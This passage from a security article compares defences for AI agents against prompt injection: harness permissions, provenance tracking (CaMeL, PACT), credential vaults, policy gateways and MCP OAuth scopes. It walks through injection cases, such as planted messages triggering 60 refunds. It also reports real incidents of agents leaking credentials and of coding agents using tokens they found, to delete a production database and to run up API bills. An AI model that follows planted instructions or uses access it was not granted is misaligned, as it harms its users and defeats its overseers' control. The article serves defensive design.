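The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks used ordinary actions that don't look dangerous, such as writing to a project file. Separate permissions made the largest difference, and they prevented no more repairs than shared rules did. They did slow the work, partly because agents often retried refused calls.

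The model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the low figure is mostly due to the harness, not the model's caution. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file the agent loads automatically. Text in such a file can influence how the first agent divides the work and which permissions it passes on. The test is small, with one model and five simple bugs, and the people who ran it also designed the defense. But it shows that results like Progent's are not limited to AgentDojo or GPT-4o.

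### Tracking where data came from

Dividing the work between an agent that can read and another that can act helps, but it helps less when a single call requires untrusted data, such as a call to send an email whose text comes from a web page. The harness then needs to track which data went into which argument.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to do this. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on it, CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that executes a plan line by line. Suppose an employee asks the agent to email Priya the delivery date from a supplier's latest message, and gives both addresses. The first model, called the privileged model, reads only this request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

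```python
message = latest_email(sender="orders@supplier.example")
date = extract(message, "delivery date")   # second model
send_email(to="priya@shop.example", body=date)
```

The interpreter fetches the message and labels it with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant access to anything. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the message and returns the date. It has no tools. The interpreter stores the date in a variable with labels that trace it to the supplier's message.

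Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call. Here the address came from the employee and the body from the supplier, so a sensible policy would allow the call.

Suppose the supplier's message also contains an instruction to forward the last three invoices to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the message, and the plan has no line that forwards invoices. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so at worst Priya receives a wrong date or other text from the attacker.

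The labels matter more when the plan takes an address from the message, for example when the employee asks the agent to reply to whoever the supplier names. A planted instruction could then replace the address. In a case study of CaMeL, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the interpreter can stop this kind of substitution, because the label shows where the new address came from.

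CaMeL protects an agent partly by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. This design suits a task like Alice's to-do list poorly, because the steps are in an email that the privileged model never reads.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Betser and colleagues describe the number of tasks it completes as very low. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial reduction. On the three strongest models tested, Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, stopped every attack and completed between 38.1 and 46.4 percent of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. Both groups were promoting rival systems, but their two separate comparisons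 make it hard to accept that CaMeL barely reduces task completion.

PACT tries to recover lost tasks by giving each argument a role. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page to be emailed to her boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. PACT treats the recipient as a target, which needs a trusted source, and the body as content, which doesn't. Other roles cover commands, credentials, object selection, and settings that change a tool's behavior.

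PACT ranks sources by trust, with trusted constants at the top, followed by the user's instructions, tool outputs and external content. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both sources and takes the lower level of trust:

```
trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))
```

A summary that mixes the user's words with a web page therefore has only the page's level of trust. Before each call, PACT compares each argument's trust level with the minimum for that argument's role and blocks the call if any argument is below its minimum.

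Fan and colleagues say that CaMeL makes one decision about a whole call and so can't treat the recipient and the body differently. This may overstate the contrast. According to *CaMeLoT*, a CaMeL policy receives each argument's labels, so someone could write a policy that treats the arguments differently. The practical difference may be in the policies people have written.

With correct labels and roles, PACT made no errors in the paper's test cases. In real use, software has to infer both. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic process assigned the right role 87.1 percent of the time and the right source 77.4 percent of the time. It is supposed to choose the more cautious label when in doubt, so many of these mistakes should block legitimate work rather than admit attacks. Even with perfect labels, PACT doesn't stop harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain external content,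 or a dangerous call whose arguments all come from trusted sources.

Source tracking would handle the refund example without a rule about order 1182. The other 59 order numbers came from a customer's message, so a harness that required a trusted source for order numbers would refuse them. Source tracking is harder to apply to an agent that handles the day's complaints, because its legitimate order numbers also come from customers. PACT allows a trusted procedure to certify a value for a particular role. A shop could use such a procedure to confirm that the customer who wrote the message had placed the order, which would allow ordinary complaints and still exclude the friends' orders.

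### Who writes the rules

All of these checks need rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because Progent's guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete, and people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The paper adds that hostile text in a tool result might lead Progent to loosen its rules during a task.

The comparison of old and new rules addresses the second criticism, because a change that loosens the rules can't take effect without approval. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the update process while approving every change, and the attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

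The first criticism is harder to answer. A model can write rules from the user's request but can leave something out. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the initial limits omitted write access that the repair needed. A missing permission causes a failure that somebody may notice, but an overly broad one may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

People can reduce the risk by writing a few fixed rules for the cases they understand best. Progent lets an organization set rules that apply before the generated ones and can't be overridden by them. A shop could forbid refunds above $500 in every task, even if a model generates a rule allowing them. Hand-written rules also eliminated the remaining attacks on Agent Security Bench, though Shi and colleagues wrote them with more information about which tools to trust than the rule-generating model had.

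Moving the check to the service wouldn't remove this work. A payment processor can write its rules once for all its customers, whereas each harness developer has to write or generate new ones. But the processor can't write a rule about order 1182 unless somebody tells it what the employee asked for.

### Code that runs beside the harness

Many agents can run shell commands or programs the model has written. If this code runs on the same machine and with the same permissions as the harness, it may be able to change the harness's rules or make its own requests. Bouras and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the harness or its stored permissions, so something else has to prevent such changes.

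Checking the command isn't enough. CapScope may allow an agent to run `pytest`, but `pytest` loads code from the project, and an attacker may have written some of it. Once the harness approves the command, that code can do anything the operating system permits. CapScope also allows common search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the folders the agent is allowed to open with its reading tool.

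Source tracking has a related weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's restricted Python keeps features such as reflection, which lets a program inspect and alter itself. These features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

The usual reply is to run the model's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network, and to keep the harness outside it. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope needs such a sandbox, and OpenAI's environment for model-written scripts is an example of one. Isolation is less convenient for a coding agent on a developer's own computer, because the agent is useful there for running the project's real tools on the real files.

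### Calls that bypass the harness

A check in the harness applies only to calls that pass through it. Progent's coverage, for example, depends on how it is installed. A developer can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code, and it then covers all of the agent's tools. A user who can't change the agent's code can instead send its traffic through a separate Progent program, but Shi and colleagues warn that this doesn't cover built-in tools that bypass the agent's MCP connections.

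Calls can also bypass the application's check when the model provider runs the loop. The provider could run a similar check, but the developer would then depend on the rules the provider supports.

Advocates of harness checks can reply that every checkpoint has this limitation. Shajari (2026) says in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that a check may sit in a harness, a gateway or the service itself, as long as it protects the point where the effect occurs. A harness protects that point if it is the only program that can make the request. A developer can arrange this for a small application with one token and a fixed set of tools.

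The arrangement fails as soon as another program has the same token. A script that finds the shop's token in a configuration file can send a refund request directly to the payment processor. The processor can't distinguish this request from one that passed the harness's rules, because the harness's own requests carry the same token and don't include proof that the rules were checked.

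## The case for a broker that holds the credential

A credential broker stores a token and attaches it to outgoing requests, so the agent, the code the agent writes and often the harness can work without the token. If only the broker has the token, a payment processor that receives it can infer that the request came through the broker.

If a credential is never in an agent's conversation or on its machine, the agent can't disclose it or use it to contact a service directly. This is true however the model behaves, even if it follows a malicious instruction. Harness checks such as Progent still let a few attacks through in tests, and better-written malicious instructions might get more through.

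### How agents expose and find credentials

Okta sells software for managing logins and permissions, including those of AI agents. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's tests of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can read files, browse the web and run commands on its owner's computer. In one test, the agent ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions and had to fill in an inquiry form on the mock website of a pie business. Although nobody had asked for its credentials, the agent entered its whole store of them in the email address field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token.

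Agents with stronger models did better, but not reliably. In one test, the testers played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to instruct the agent. They eventually obtained a token from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another test, an agent disclosed a token for a test Gmail account and then immediately advised its user to revoke it. Claude-based agents also refused many suspicious requests. Kirk and Daly describe individual cases and give no rates, and Okta sells the kind of control they recommend. Still, the Gmail case shows that a model can recognize a disclosure as dangerous and make it anyway.

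In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organization that tests AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server that held an API key for METR's account with a model developer (METR, 2026). A flaw in the web app that controlled the agents silently disabled its login page, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, got an agent to reveal the key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR lost no money because the developer had granted the credits for free, but free credits also had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The theft didn't stand out because METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages from large evaluations.

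The attacker kept spending for longer than the app was exposed, which is typical when a bearer token is copied. A broker would have prevented the attacker from copying the key. It might not have ended the spending, because the attacker had also set up lasting access to the server and could have sent requests through the broker from there, but it could still have tracked the spending and stopped it at a limit.

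Agents also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, and it found a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but the token also permitted deletion, so the agent was able to remove the production data with a single request.

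Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found a token on the user's machine and Railway's API accepted it, as it would have from any script. Crane thought he might have lost three months of data, but he said in an April 27 update, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Railway had recovered it. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

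If PocketOS had kept this token in a broker, the agent wouldn't have found it in a file. But PocketOS hadn't created the token for the agent, and a broker protects only the secrets that somebody moves into it. People who set up a broker for their agents may well forget to add the tokens they use themselves.

An unconfirmed post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a smaller incident. A coding agent reached the limit of its user's subscription, then wrote a program that used API keys from a project file, which cost the user about $453 in one day. The user's production application shared one of the keys, so the user couldn't tell how much of that key's bill came from the agent. A broker that identifies each caller would have recorded the agent's share.

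### A request through Anthropic's vault

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first design kept the harness, the session log, the code Claude wrote and the credentials in one container. An attacker could steal the credentials just by planting an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment, then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

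Anthropic then moved the harness and the credentials out of the container, which is now only a sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files. Suppose the shop in the refund example runs its agent on this service, and the payment processor has an MCP server. A refund would go through these steps:

1. The shop stores the processor's token in a vault, along with the address of the processor's MCP server. Anthropic's API accepts the token but never returns it.
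2. The shop starts a session for the employee's task and names the vault that the session may use.
3. Claude emits a refund call. The call goes to a proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy looks in the session's vault for a credential that matches the server's address, and retrieves it.
5. The proxy attaches the credential and sends the call to the payment processor.

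Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the processor's token. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the proxy decrypts credentials only on demand, and retrieving one requires a signed request. For Git, Anthropic instead connects the repository's token when it sets up the sandbox, so the agent can fetch and upload code without handling the token.

Pluto Security, an outside firm, tested the service from inside the sandbox. It found that vault credentials never entered the sandbox and that the agent couldn't list them. The firm judged that an attacker who fully controls the model can no longer steal these tokens but can still misuse the tools the agent already has.

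A vault usually belongs to one end user, so the service can receive the token of the person the agent is working for rather than a key shared by a whole organization. However, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that if a session has several vaults with a credential for the same server, the session uses the first match. A call could therefore use the wrong person's credential, a problem similar to the one Hardy's compiler had with its two sources of authority. A developer can avoid this by giving each session only the vaults of the person it serves.

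In sessions with several agents, the vault's credentials are available to all of them, but an agent can use a credential only if the developer has listed the matching MCP server in that agent's definition. Developers can use this to separate an agent that reads untrusted text from one that issues refunds, much as CapScope separated its runner from its patcher.

### Placeholder keys

Many command-line programs don't use MCP. They expect an API key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system makes available to a program. If the variable held the real key, any code in the sandbox could read it.

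Anthropic's solution is to put a placeholder in the variable. The program copies it into a request as if it were the key, and a proxy at the edge of the sandbox's network replaces it with the real key. With an invented placeholder, the request header changes like this:

```
inside the sandbox:    Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a
after the proxy:       Authorization: Bearer the-real-key
```

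The developer lists the hosts, or internet domains, for which the proxy may make this substitution. A host that isn't on the list receives only the placeholder, which is useless there. Without the list, a planted instruction could get the agent to send a request with the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would insert the real key.

Developers can also turn this restriction off. Anthropic's *Credentials* warns that the sandbox's general network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go. Pluto Security found that this policy allows the whole internet by default. With both settings open, the agent cannot see the key but can still send it anywhere on the internet.

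A second setting controls where in a request the proxy may insert the real key. Most services read the key from a header, while the body often includes text the agent is working on. If the proxy also replaces placeholders in the body, the real key could end up in a message or document at an approved service, where other people might read it. Anthropic describes headers alone as the narrower choice, but the default allows replacement in both headers and the body.

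Programs that do more with the key than send it can have trouble with a placeholder. Some check the key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others use the key to sign each request, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. The replacement also applies only to outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the actual token enters the sandbox. Anthropic advises developers to make this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

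Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says most command-line programs that send their key in a web request work with a placeholder in place of the real key, including those of Notion and Sentry. Other companies use similar designs. Docker substitutes the real credential only in requests to hosts the user has configured, and Anthropic says Vercel's firewall attaches credentials at the network boundary of Vercel's sandboxes.

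The list of hosts can't limit what the agent does at an approved host. Anthropic's list accepts hostnames but not paths, so the proxy attaches the key to requests for any operation at that host. If PocketOS had given its agent a placeholder for the Railway token and permitted only Railway's API as a host, the agent could still have sent the same deletion request with the placeholder. The proxy would have attached the real token, and the database would have been deleted even though the agent never saw the token.

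### Narrow scopes as well as hidden keys

A token with a narrow scope limits what a thief can do with it. Anthropic calls this "an obvious mitigation" but didn't want to rely on it, because engineers would have to make assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. One of their earlier assumptions about Claude's limits had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process, so they built a workaround into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the workaround was no longer needed.

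This is a good reason to hide tokens from the model, but it doesn't justify giving those tokens broad scopes. If a model finds an unexpected use for a limited token, it can probably do the same thing through the proxy, because the proxy attaches the token to the model's calls. The design therefore still relies on the assumption about what the model can't do, and a broader scope makes that assumption riskier.

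Hidden keys and narrow scopes work well together, and Anthropic's documentation combines them. In its example, a user named Alice has a Slack credential in her vault with two scopes, one for reading channels and one for writing messages. An attacker who controls the agent can't copy the credential from the vault to use later on another machine. Even while controlling the agent, the attacker can't use the credential for actions outside those scopes, such as removing members from the workspace.

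Narrow tokens help only if the service offers them and people choose them. Crane complains that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, though its interface didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS had one for the whole account. They may both be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works rather than which operations it permits. A token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete the production volume. (Railway's OAuth option has more detailed permissions, but it is meant for third-party applications.)

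### Gateways that decide on each call

The proxy in Managed Agents selects a credential by session and server address and has no rule about which refunds to allow. Anthropic lets developers require confirmation before a tool runs, and Pluto Security found that confirmation is the default for MCP tools. When it is required, the session pauses until the developer's application, not the proxy, allows or denies the call.

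A gateway can hold credentials like a broker and also decide whether to allow each call. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for agents from Amazon's cloud division AWS, includes such a gateway. According to AWS, an authorizer first controls who may use the gateway, and a credential provider later supplies the credentials the gateway needs to call the target. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says agents never get direct access to long-term secrets.

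A policy engine makes its decision between those two steps. It compares each tool call with rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example for refunds, shown here with a shortened gateway name:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
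) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first word makes this a rule that allows a call. The next three lines limit it to callers who logged in through OAuth, to the refund tool, and to one gateway. The conditions after `when` require that the user is John and the refund is below $500. John's name comes from the OAuth token that the caller presented to the gateway, so the model can't change it by writing a different name in the tool call. The model does write the call's arguments, including the refund amount.

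If no rule permits a call, the gateway refuses it. A rule can also begin with `forbid`, and the gateway refuses any call that matches such a rule, even if another rule permits it. An organization could therefore forbid all refunds above $1,000 in one rule, and no later rule could accidentally allow them. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* tests a simpler limit, a rule that permits refunds below $1,000. The gateway allows a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 one.

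Even short rules can contain mistakes. AWS states the requirement for John's policy as "$500 or less," but the condition `< 500` refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error is on the safe side, and John would probably complain about it, but one that allowed too large a refund could go unnoticed for months. AWS can generate a Cedar policy from a sentence in plain English, and tells customers to verify that the result matches what they wanted.

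These rules resemble the ones Progent applies in the harness, but a gateway applies them outside the agent's code. Code that the agent writes can't edit the rules, and a security team can change them without touching the agent, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) points out. One set of rules can cover agents from different developers. A gateway can also check the text of a call. Since June 2026, AgentCore's policies can use the results of checks for harmful content and sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

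A gateway lacks some of the information the harness has, because it doesn't receive the conversation. To enforce a rule, like those in PACT, that the order number must come from a trusted source, the gateway would need the harness to report the source and would have to trust the harness.

A gateway also depends on checking the identity of its callers. AWS's tutorial turns that check off for simplicity and says to use a proper one in production. If a shop forgot to turn it on, anybody who could reach the gateway could request a refund, and the gateway would become a confused deputy itself, issuing the refund with the shop's authority. The username condition in John's policy would prevent this, since an anonymous caller has no username tag.

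### The refund example with each kind of broker

In the refund example, a broker that only attaches keys doesn't prevent the loss. The model makes 60 refund calls, the broker attaches the shop's token to each one, and the shop loses $2,400. The attacker didn't use the planted message to try to get the token, because the attack only required the agent to use it.

A gateway can stop the extra refunds, but only if it has the right rule. AWS's sample policy would allow all 60, since each refund is only $40. The rule has to identify the order the employee meant, and a policy written in advance can't include that order's number, 1182.

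Cedar policies in AgentCore can compare a call's arguments with tags in the caller's OAuth token, which offers a way around this. Suppose the employee opens order 1182 and starts the agent from that screen. The shop's login system could issue the harness a token for the gateway that includes the order number as a tag. With this invented condition, one policy would then work for every order:

```
when {
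  principal.hasTag("order_id") &&
  context.input.order_id == principal.getTag("order_id")
}
```

The gateway would allow the refund for order 1182 and refuse the 59 others. The planted message can change the order number in the tool call but not in the token, because the login system set the token's number before the agent read any messages. This check, like having ordinary code fill in the order number, works only when some program knows the order before the task begins.

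Like Progent's rule, this policy would still allow 60 refunds of order 1182, because it doesn't consider earlier calls. AWS now offers "temporal policies" for such cases. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a post reprinted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes how the gateway uses them to judge an agent's behavior over a series of actions. They are written in Dogwood, a new policy language built on Cedar.

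### Many credentials in one place

A broker that serves many agents is a valuable target, because an attacker who breaks into it may be able to use every customer's tokens, rather than the few they might find on one agent's machine. Attackers did something similar in 2025, when they stole tokens from Drift, a Salesloft chat product, and used them to get into many other companies' accounts.

Encryption protects stored secrets, but an attacker may be able to use them without reading them. Pluto Security found in its tests of Managed Agents that a single API key gave access to all the agents, sessions and event logs in a workspace, with no way to limit the key to certain agents. Somebody who stole that key couldn't retrieve the tokens in the vaults, but they could presumably start a new session, name a vault and have an agent make calls with that vault's credentials. Keeping the payment processor's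 token in a vault would therefore still leave the shop with the risk of losing the key that lets agents use it.

Keeping credentials in one place also has advantages. After the theft, METR had to find the compromised server, replace every credential on it and wipe the researcher's laptop. In Managed Agents, a developer can replace a key in the vault, and running sessions use the new key on their next call. A broker can also record every use of a credential in one log, which could have made the traffic from METR's stolen key easier to notice. A large provider can probably protect a vault better than most small companies can protect configuration files on their employees' laptops, though a successful attack on the provider would affect many more people.

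A broker can reduce the danger by limiting which credentials each caller may use. Anthropic's per-user vaults partly do this. Docker separates supplying a credential from approving its use, but Docker's launcher makes all of a user's custom secrets available to each sandbox it creates.

### Requests that never reach the broker

A broker can act only on requests that pass through it, so the network has to block the other ways out. Pluto Security tried to get around the proxy in Managed Agents and failed. The sandbox couldn't look up internet addresses itself, a firewall blocked direct connections, and the proxy checked a token on every request.

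These protections apply only inside the sandbox. A custom tool runs in the developer's own application, along with any credential it needs. Pluto Security also found that the agent could read secrets the developer had put in its instructions, in files or in ordinary environment variables instead of the vault. On a developer's laptop, there may be no enforced boundary. The PocketOS agent could read files and contact Railway directly, so it could have bypassed a broker on the same machine.

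An organization can't always be sure that the broker has the only copy of a credential. When the shop moves the payment processor's token into the vault, a copy may remain in a configuration file or an old message. The shop can replace the token after moving it, so that old copies stop working, or it can avoid using a shared key. For example, AWS lets its gateway authenticate to some targets with the gateway's own service role, so there is no API key for a developer to copy into a file.

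The payment processor may also accept credentials that the broker never held. The shop's accountant might have a separate token for a monthly script, and an agent that found it could issue refunds without going through the gateway, so the gateway's rules wouldn't apply. The processor would still receive the request, because every refund requires one.

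## The case for checking at the service that performs the action

A refund takes place when the payment processor changes its records and sends the money. The shop's harness, its broker, the accountant's monthly script and a thief with a copied token all reach the processor by different routes, but it can refuse a request from any of them, even one that the harness or broker allowed. No other component can block every refund, which is the main reason for putting the check at the processor.

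The processor can also use its current records to settle conflicts between agents. Suppose two employees ask their agents, within the same second, to refund the order. Each harness checks that the order hasn't been refunded yet and lets the call through. Only the processor can accept one request and refuse the other.

A service can also protect customers who haven't set up their own checks. For example, when Railway added its delay on deletions, customers didn't have to install anything in their agents to benefit.

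But a service can check a request using only its own records and what arrives with the request. How well it can check an agent therefore depends largely on what the token contains.

### The MCP rules

In OAuth, the client is the program that requests access, the resource server is the service that holds the protected data or performs the protected action, and the authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which contains the rules in the July 28, 2026 revision, makes the tool server a resource server. The client is normally part of the harness.

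Suppose the payment processor runs its own MCP server, and the shop's harness has never used it before. The first refund goes through these steps:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The harness sends the employee's browser to one of these authorization servers, along with a field called `resource` that contains the address of the processor's MCP server.
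3. The employee logs in and approves the scopes, and the authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server.
4. The harness repeats its request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server and that its scopes cover the call.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the same steps for an assistant that fetches a presentation from a company's file store. The file store lists the authorization servers it trusts, so the assistant doesn't have to guess where to ask for permission, and an attacker has less opportunity to send it to the wrong place.

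The server named in the `resource` field is the token's audience, the only server that should accept the token. Suppose the shop's agent also uses a parcel-tracking server that relies on the same authorization server. If tokens had no audience, whoever ran the parcel server could try a token received from the harness at the payment processor. MCP requires every server to reject a token issued for a different one. Dissanayaka considers confusion over audiences the most common way attackers exploit these systems in production. The harness must send the field even if the authorization server ignores it, but only an authorization server that supports audience binding will bind the token to its audience.

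Many MCP servers translate a tool call into a request to another company's API, which performs the action. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids such a server to forward the token it received. The server has to get a separate token from the other company's authorization server. Otherwise, each server in a chain could reuse the token it was passing along.

As a side effect of the ban, the company at the end of the chain may receive a credential that identifies the MCP server but not the employee who wanted the refund. A check in an intermediate MCP server also does not replace one at the service, because a program with another token can call the company's API directly.

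### Asking for more scope

A harness doesn't need to request every scope at the start. If its token doesn't cover a call, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes it requires. For a refund, the refusal might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The harness can then request a new token and try again, which is called step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, the harness must treat the listed scopes as authoritative for the current operation. An agent that only reads orders would have no permission to issue refunds until it needed to issue one.

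The procedure adds permissions but doesn't remove them. When a harness requests new scopes, it should also request all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. After a day of varied work, the harness's token may permit nearly everything the agent has done. A developer who wants narrower tokens has to use a separate one for each task.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a server use a call's arguments to decide which scopes the call requires. A payment processor could require `refunds:write` for most refunds and an additional scope for refunds above $500. Surapani and colleagues describe MCP's checks as having no policy on arguments. This is right in that the protocol doesn't define one, so the processor would have to write its own.

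Step-up authorization also needs somebody to approve the new scopes. Dissanayaka calls it "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller" and wants the agent's own software to check that each request for more scope fits what the user intended. Even the basic procedure has not worked smoothly in some clients. A user of the coding tool Cursor reports on its forum having to log out completely and consent again to add a scope (*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, February 2026). Someone who has to do this often may well approve every scope at the start.

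### What the July revision changed

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that earlier MCP revisions had already established the OAuth flows and the documents that describe each server. The July revision mainly made the relationships between servers more explicit.

For example, a client must now check the authorization server's identity whenever a response includes it. This protects against an attacker who runs one authorization server and tries to obtain a code or token from another. According to Dissanayaka, the previous revision, from November 2025, only encouraged the check. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that a client must store its registration with each authorization server separately and must not use it with any other.

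The same revision discourages the older method of having clients register themselves automatically. Instead, a client can provide the address of a public document that describes it, so an authorization server can identify a client it has never dealt with before. This doesn't establish that the client is acting for a particular employee.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol without following any of these rules. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues. More than 40 percent offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw. Some of the open servers may have had nothing to protect, like OpenAI's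 server for its public documentation. The flaws in the OAuth servers are more worrying, since their operators had tried to restrict access.

### What real scopes permit

A server can't enforce a distinction that its scopes don't make, even if it checks every token correctly. OpenAI's older connector needs the `gmail.modify` scope just to read mail, but Gmail also accepts that scope for sending. Gmail's scope check therefore wouldn't stop a thief from using the connector's token to forward the last three invoices.

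Google has a narrower scope for reading Gmail, so the problem here is the connector's requirements. OpenAI's list of connectors also includes better examples. Dropbox has separate permissions for reading file metadata and file contents, and the Google Drive tools for searching and downloading need only `drive.readonly`.

These scopes still cover whole classes of data. `Mail.Read`, the scope for the Outlook mail tools, lets the connector read both a customer's complaint and a letter from the company's lawyer. A read-only scope prevents an agent from changing the mailbox, but an agent that needs one message gets permission to read them all.

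### A token for one refund

Some OAuth tokens can be much more specific. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (internet standard RFC 9396), Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell say that scopes are adequate for requests such as reading a profile but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. They add a field called `authorization_details`, in which a client can describe the access it wants. Their main example is a payment, with an amount, a currency, and the recipient's name and bank account.

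The payment processor in the refund example could use this field for refunds. A conventional token might contain the following, with invented names:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
  "scope": "refunds"
}
```

A token for the refund the employee wanted would contain more:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
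    "identifier": "order-1182",
    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" }
  }]
}
```

Both tokens have the same audience, so only the processor's MCP server should accept them. They lead to different results when the agent follows the planted message and requests 60 refunds:

| Request | Token for "refunds" | Token for order 1182 and $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for order 1182 | Permitted | Permitted |
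| $40 for each of the 59 other orders | Permitted | Refused |
| A second $40 for order 1182 | Within the token's permission, so the processor has to check its record of refunds | The same |
| Total for one refund per order | $2,400 | $40 |

The detailed token is close to the capability Hardy wanted for the compiler, because it combines the authority with the particular thing it applies to. The gateway in the previous section got a similar result by comparing each call with an order number in the employee's login token. With a detailed token, the processor itself makes this comparison, so an agent that bypasses the gateway with this token still can't refund another order.

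A user can also give more meaningful consent. The authorization server must ask the user to approve the details in the request, so the employee can approve a $40 refund for order 1182 instead of permission to manage refunds. To enforce this consent in Lodderstedt and colleagues' design, the authorization server puts only the approved details in the token, and the service compares each call with them.

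As with the gateway, the harness has to get the token before the agent reads any messages. If it waits for the model to propose each refund and then requests a matching token, the attacker's order numbers go into the requests, and the employee would have to refuse 59 of those requests.

### Why detailed tokens are hard to use

The shop can't create this token alone. The processor has to define what a refund request may contain, and its authorization server has to support the definition. An authorization server must refuse a type or field it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled field produces an error instead of a token, unlike a misspelled name in a list of blocked tools. But a harness that works with 20 services may have to support 20 different definitions.

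Even a correctly formed request can grant more than its author intended, because an entry that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' example, an entry that lists reading and writing along with contacts and photos lets a client write to both. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos should use two entries.

The standard also gives a client no automatic way to find out which details a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a machine-readable description. An earlier version also defines an error for a token with insufficient details. With this error, the service could return the details it needs in a form that the client can put straight into its next request.

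With this error, a payment processor could respond to a vague token by asking the employee to approve the exact refund in the call. The approval request would clearly state the order and amount, but both would come from the model's call. For the 59 other orders, she would receive accurate descriptions of refunds and would have to notice that she had never asked for them.

Detailed tokens also protect the shop only if the processor stops accepting broader ones from the same agent. With the accountant's general refund token, the agent could still issue all 60 refunds, even if the processor checked every token correctly. A check at the service covers every route, but the broadest token somebody can use on a route determines what they can do through it.

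### When one agent asks another

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent that has different tools and credentials. If the second agent uses its own permissions without checking those of the person who made the original request, it can become a confused deputy. The service that holds the data receives a valid request from the second agent and may be unable to identify the person who will receive the answer.

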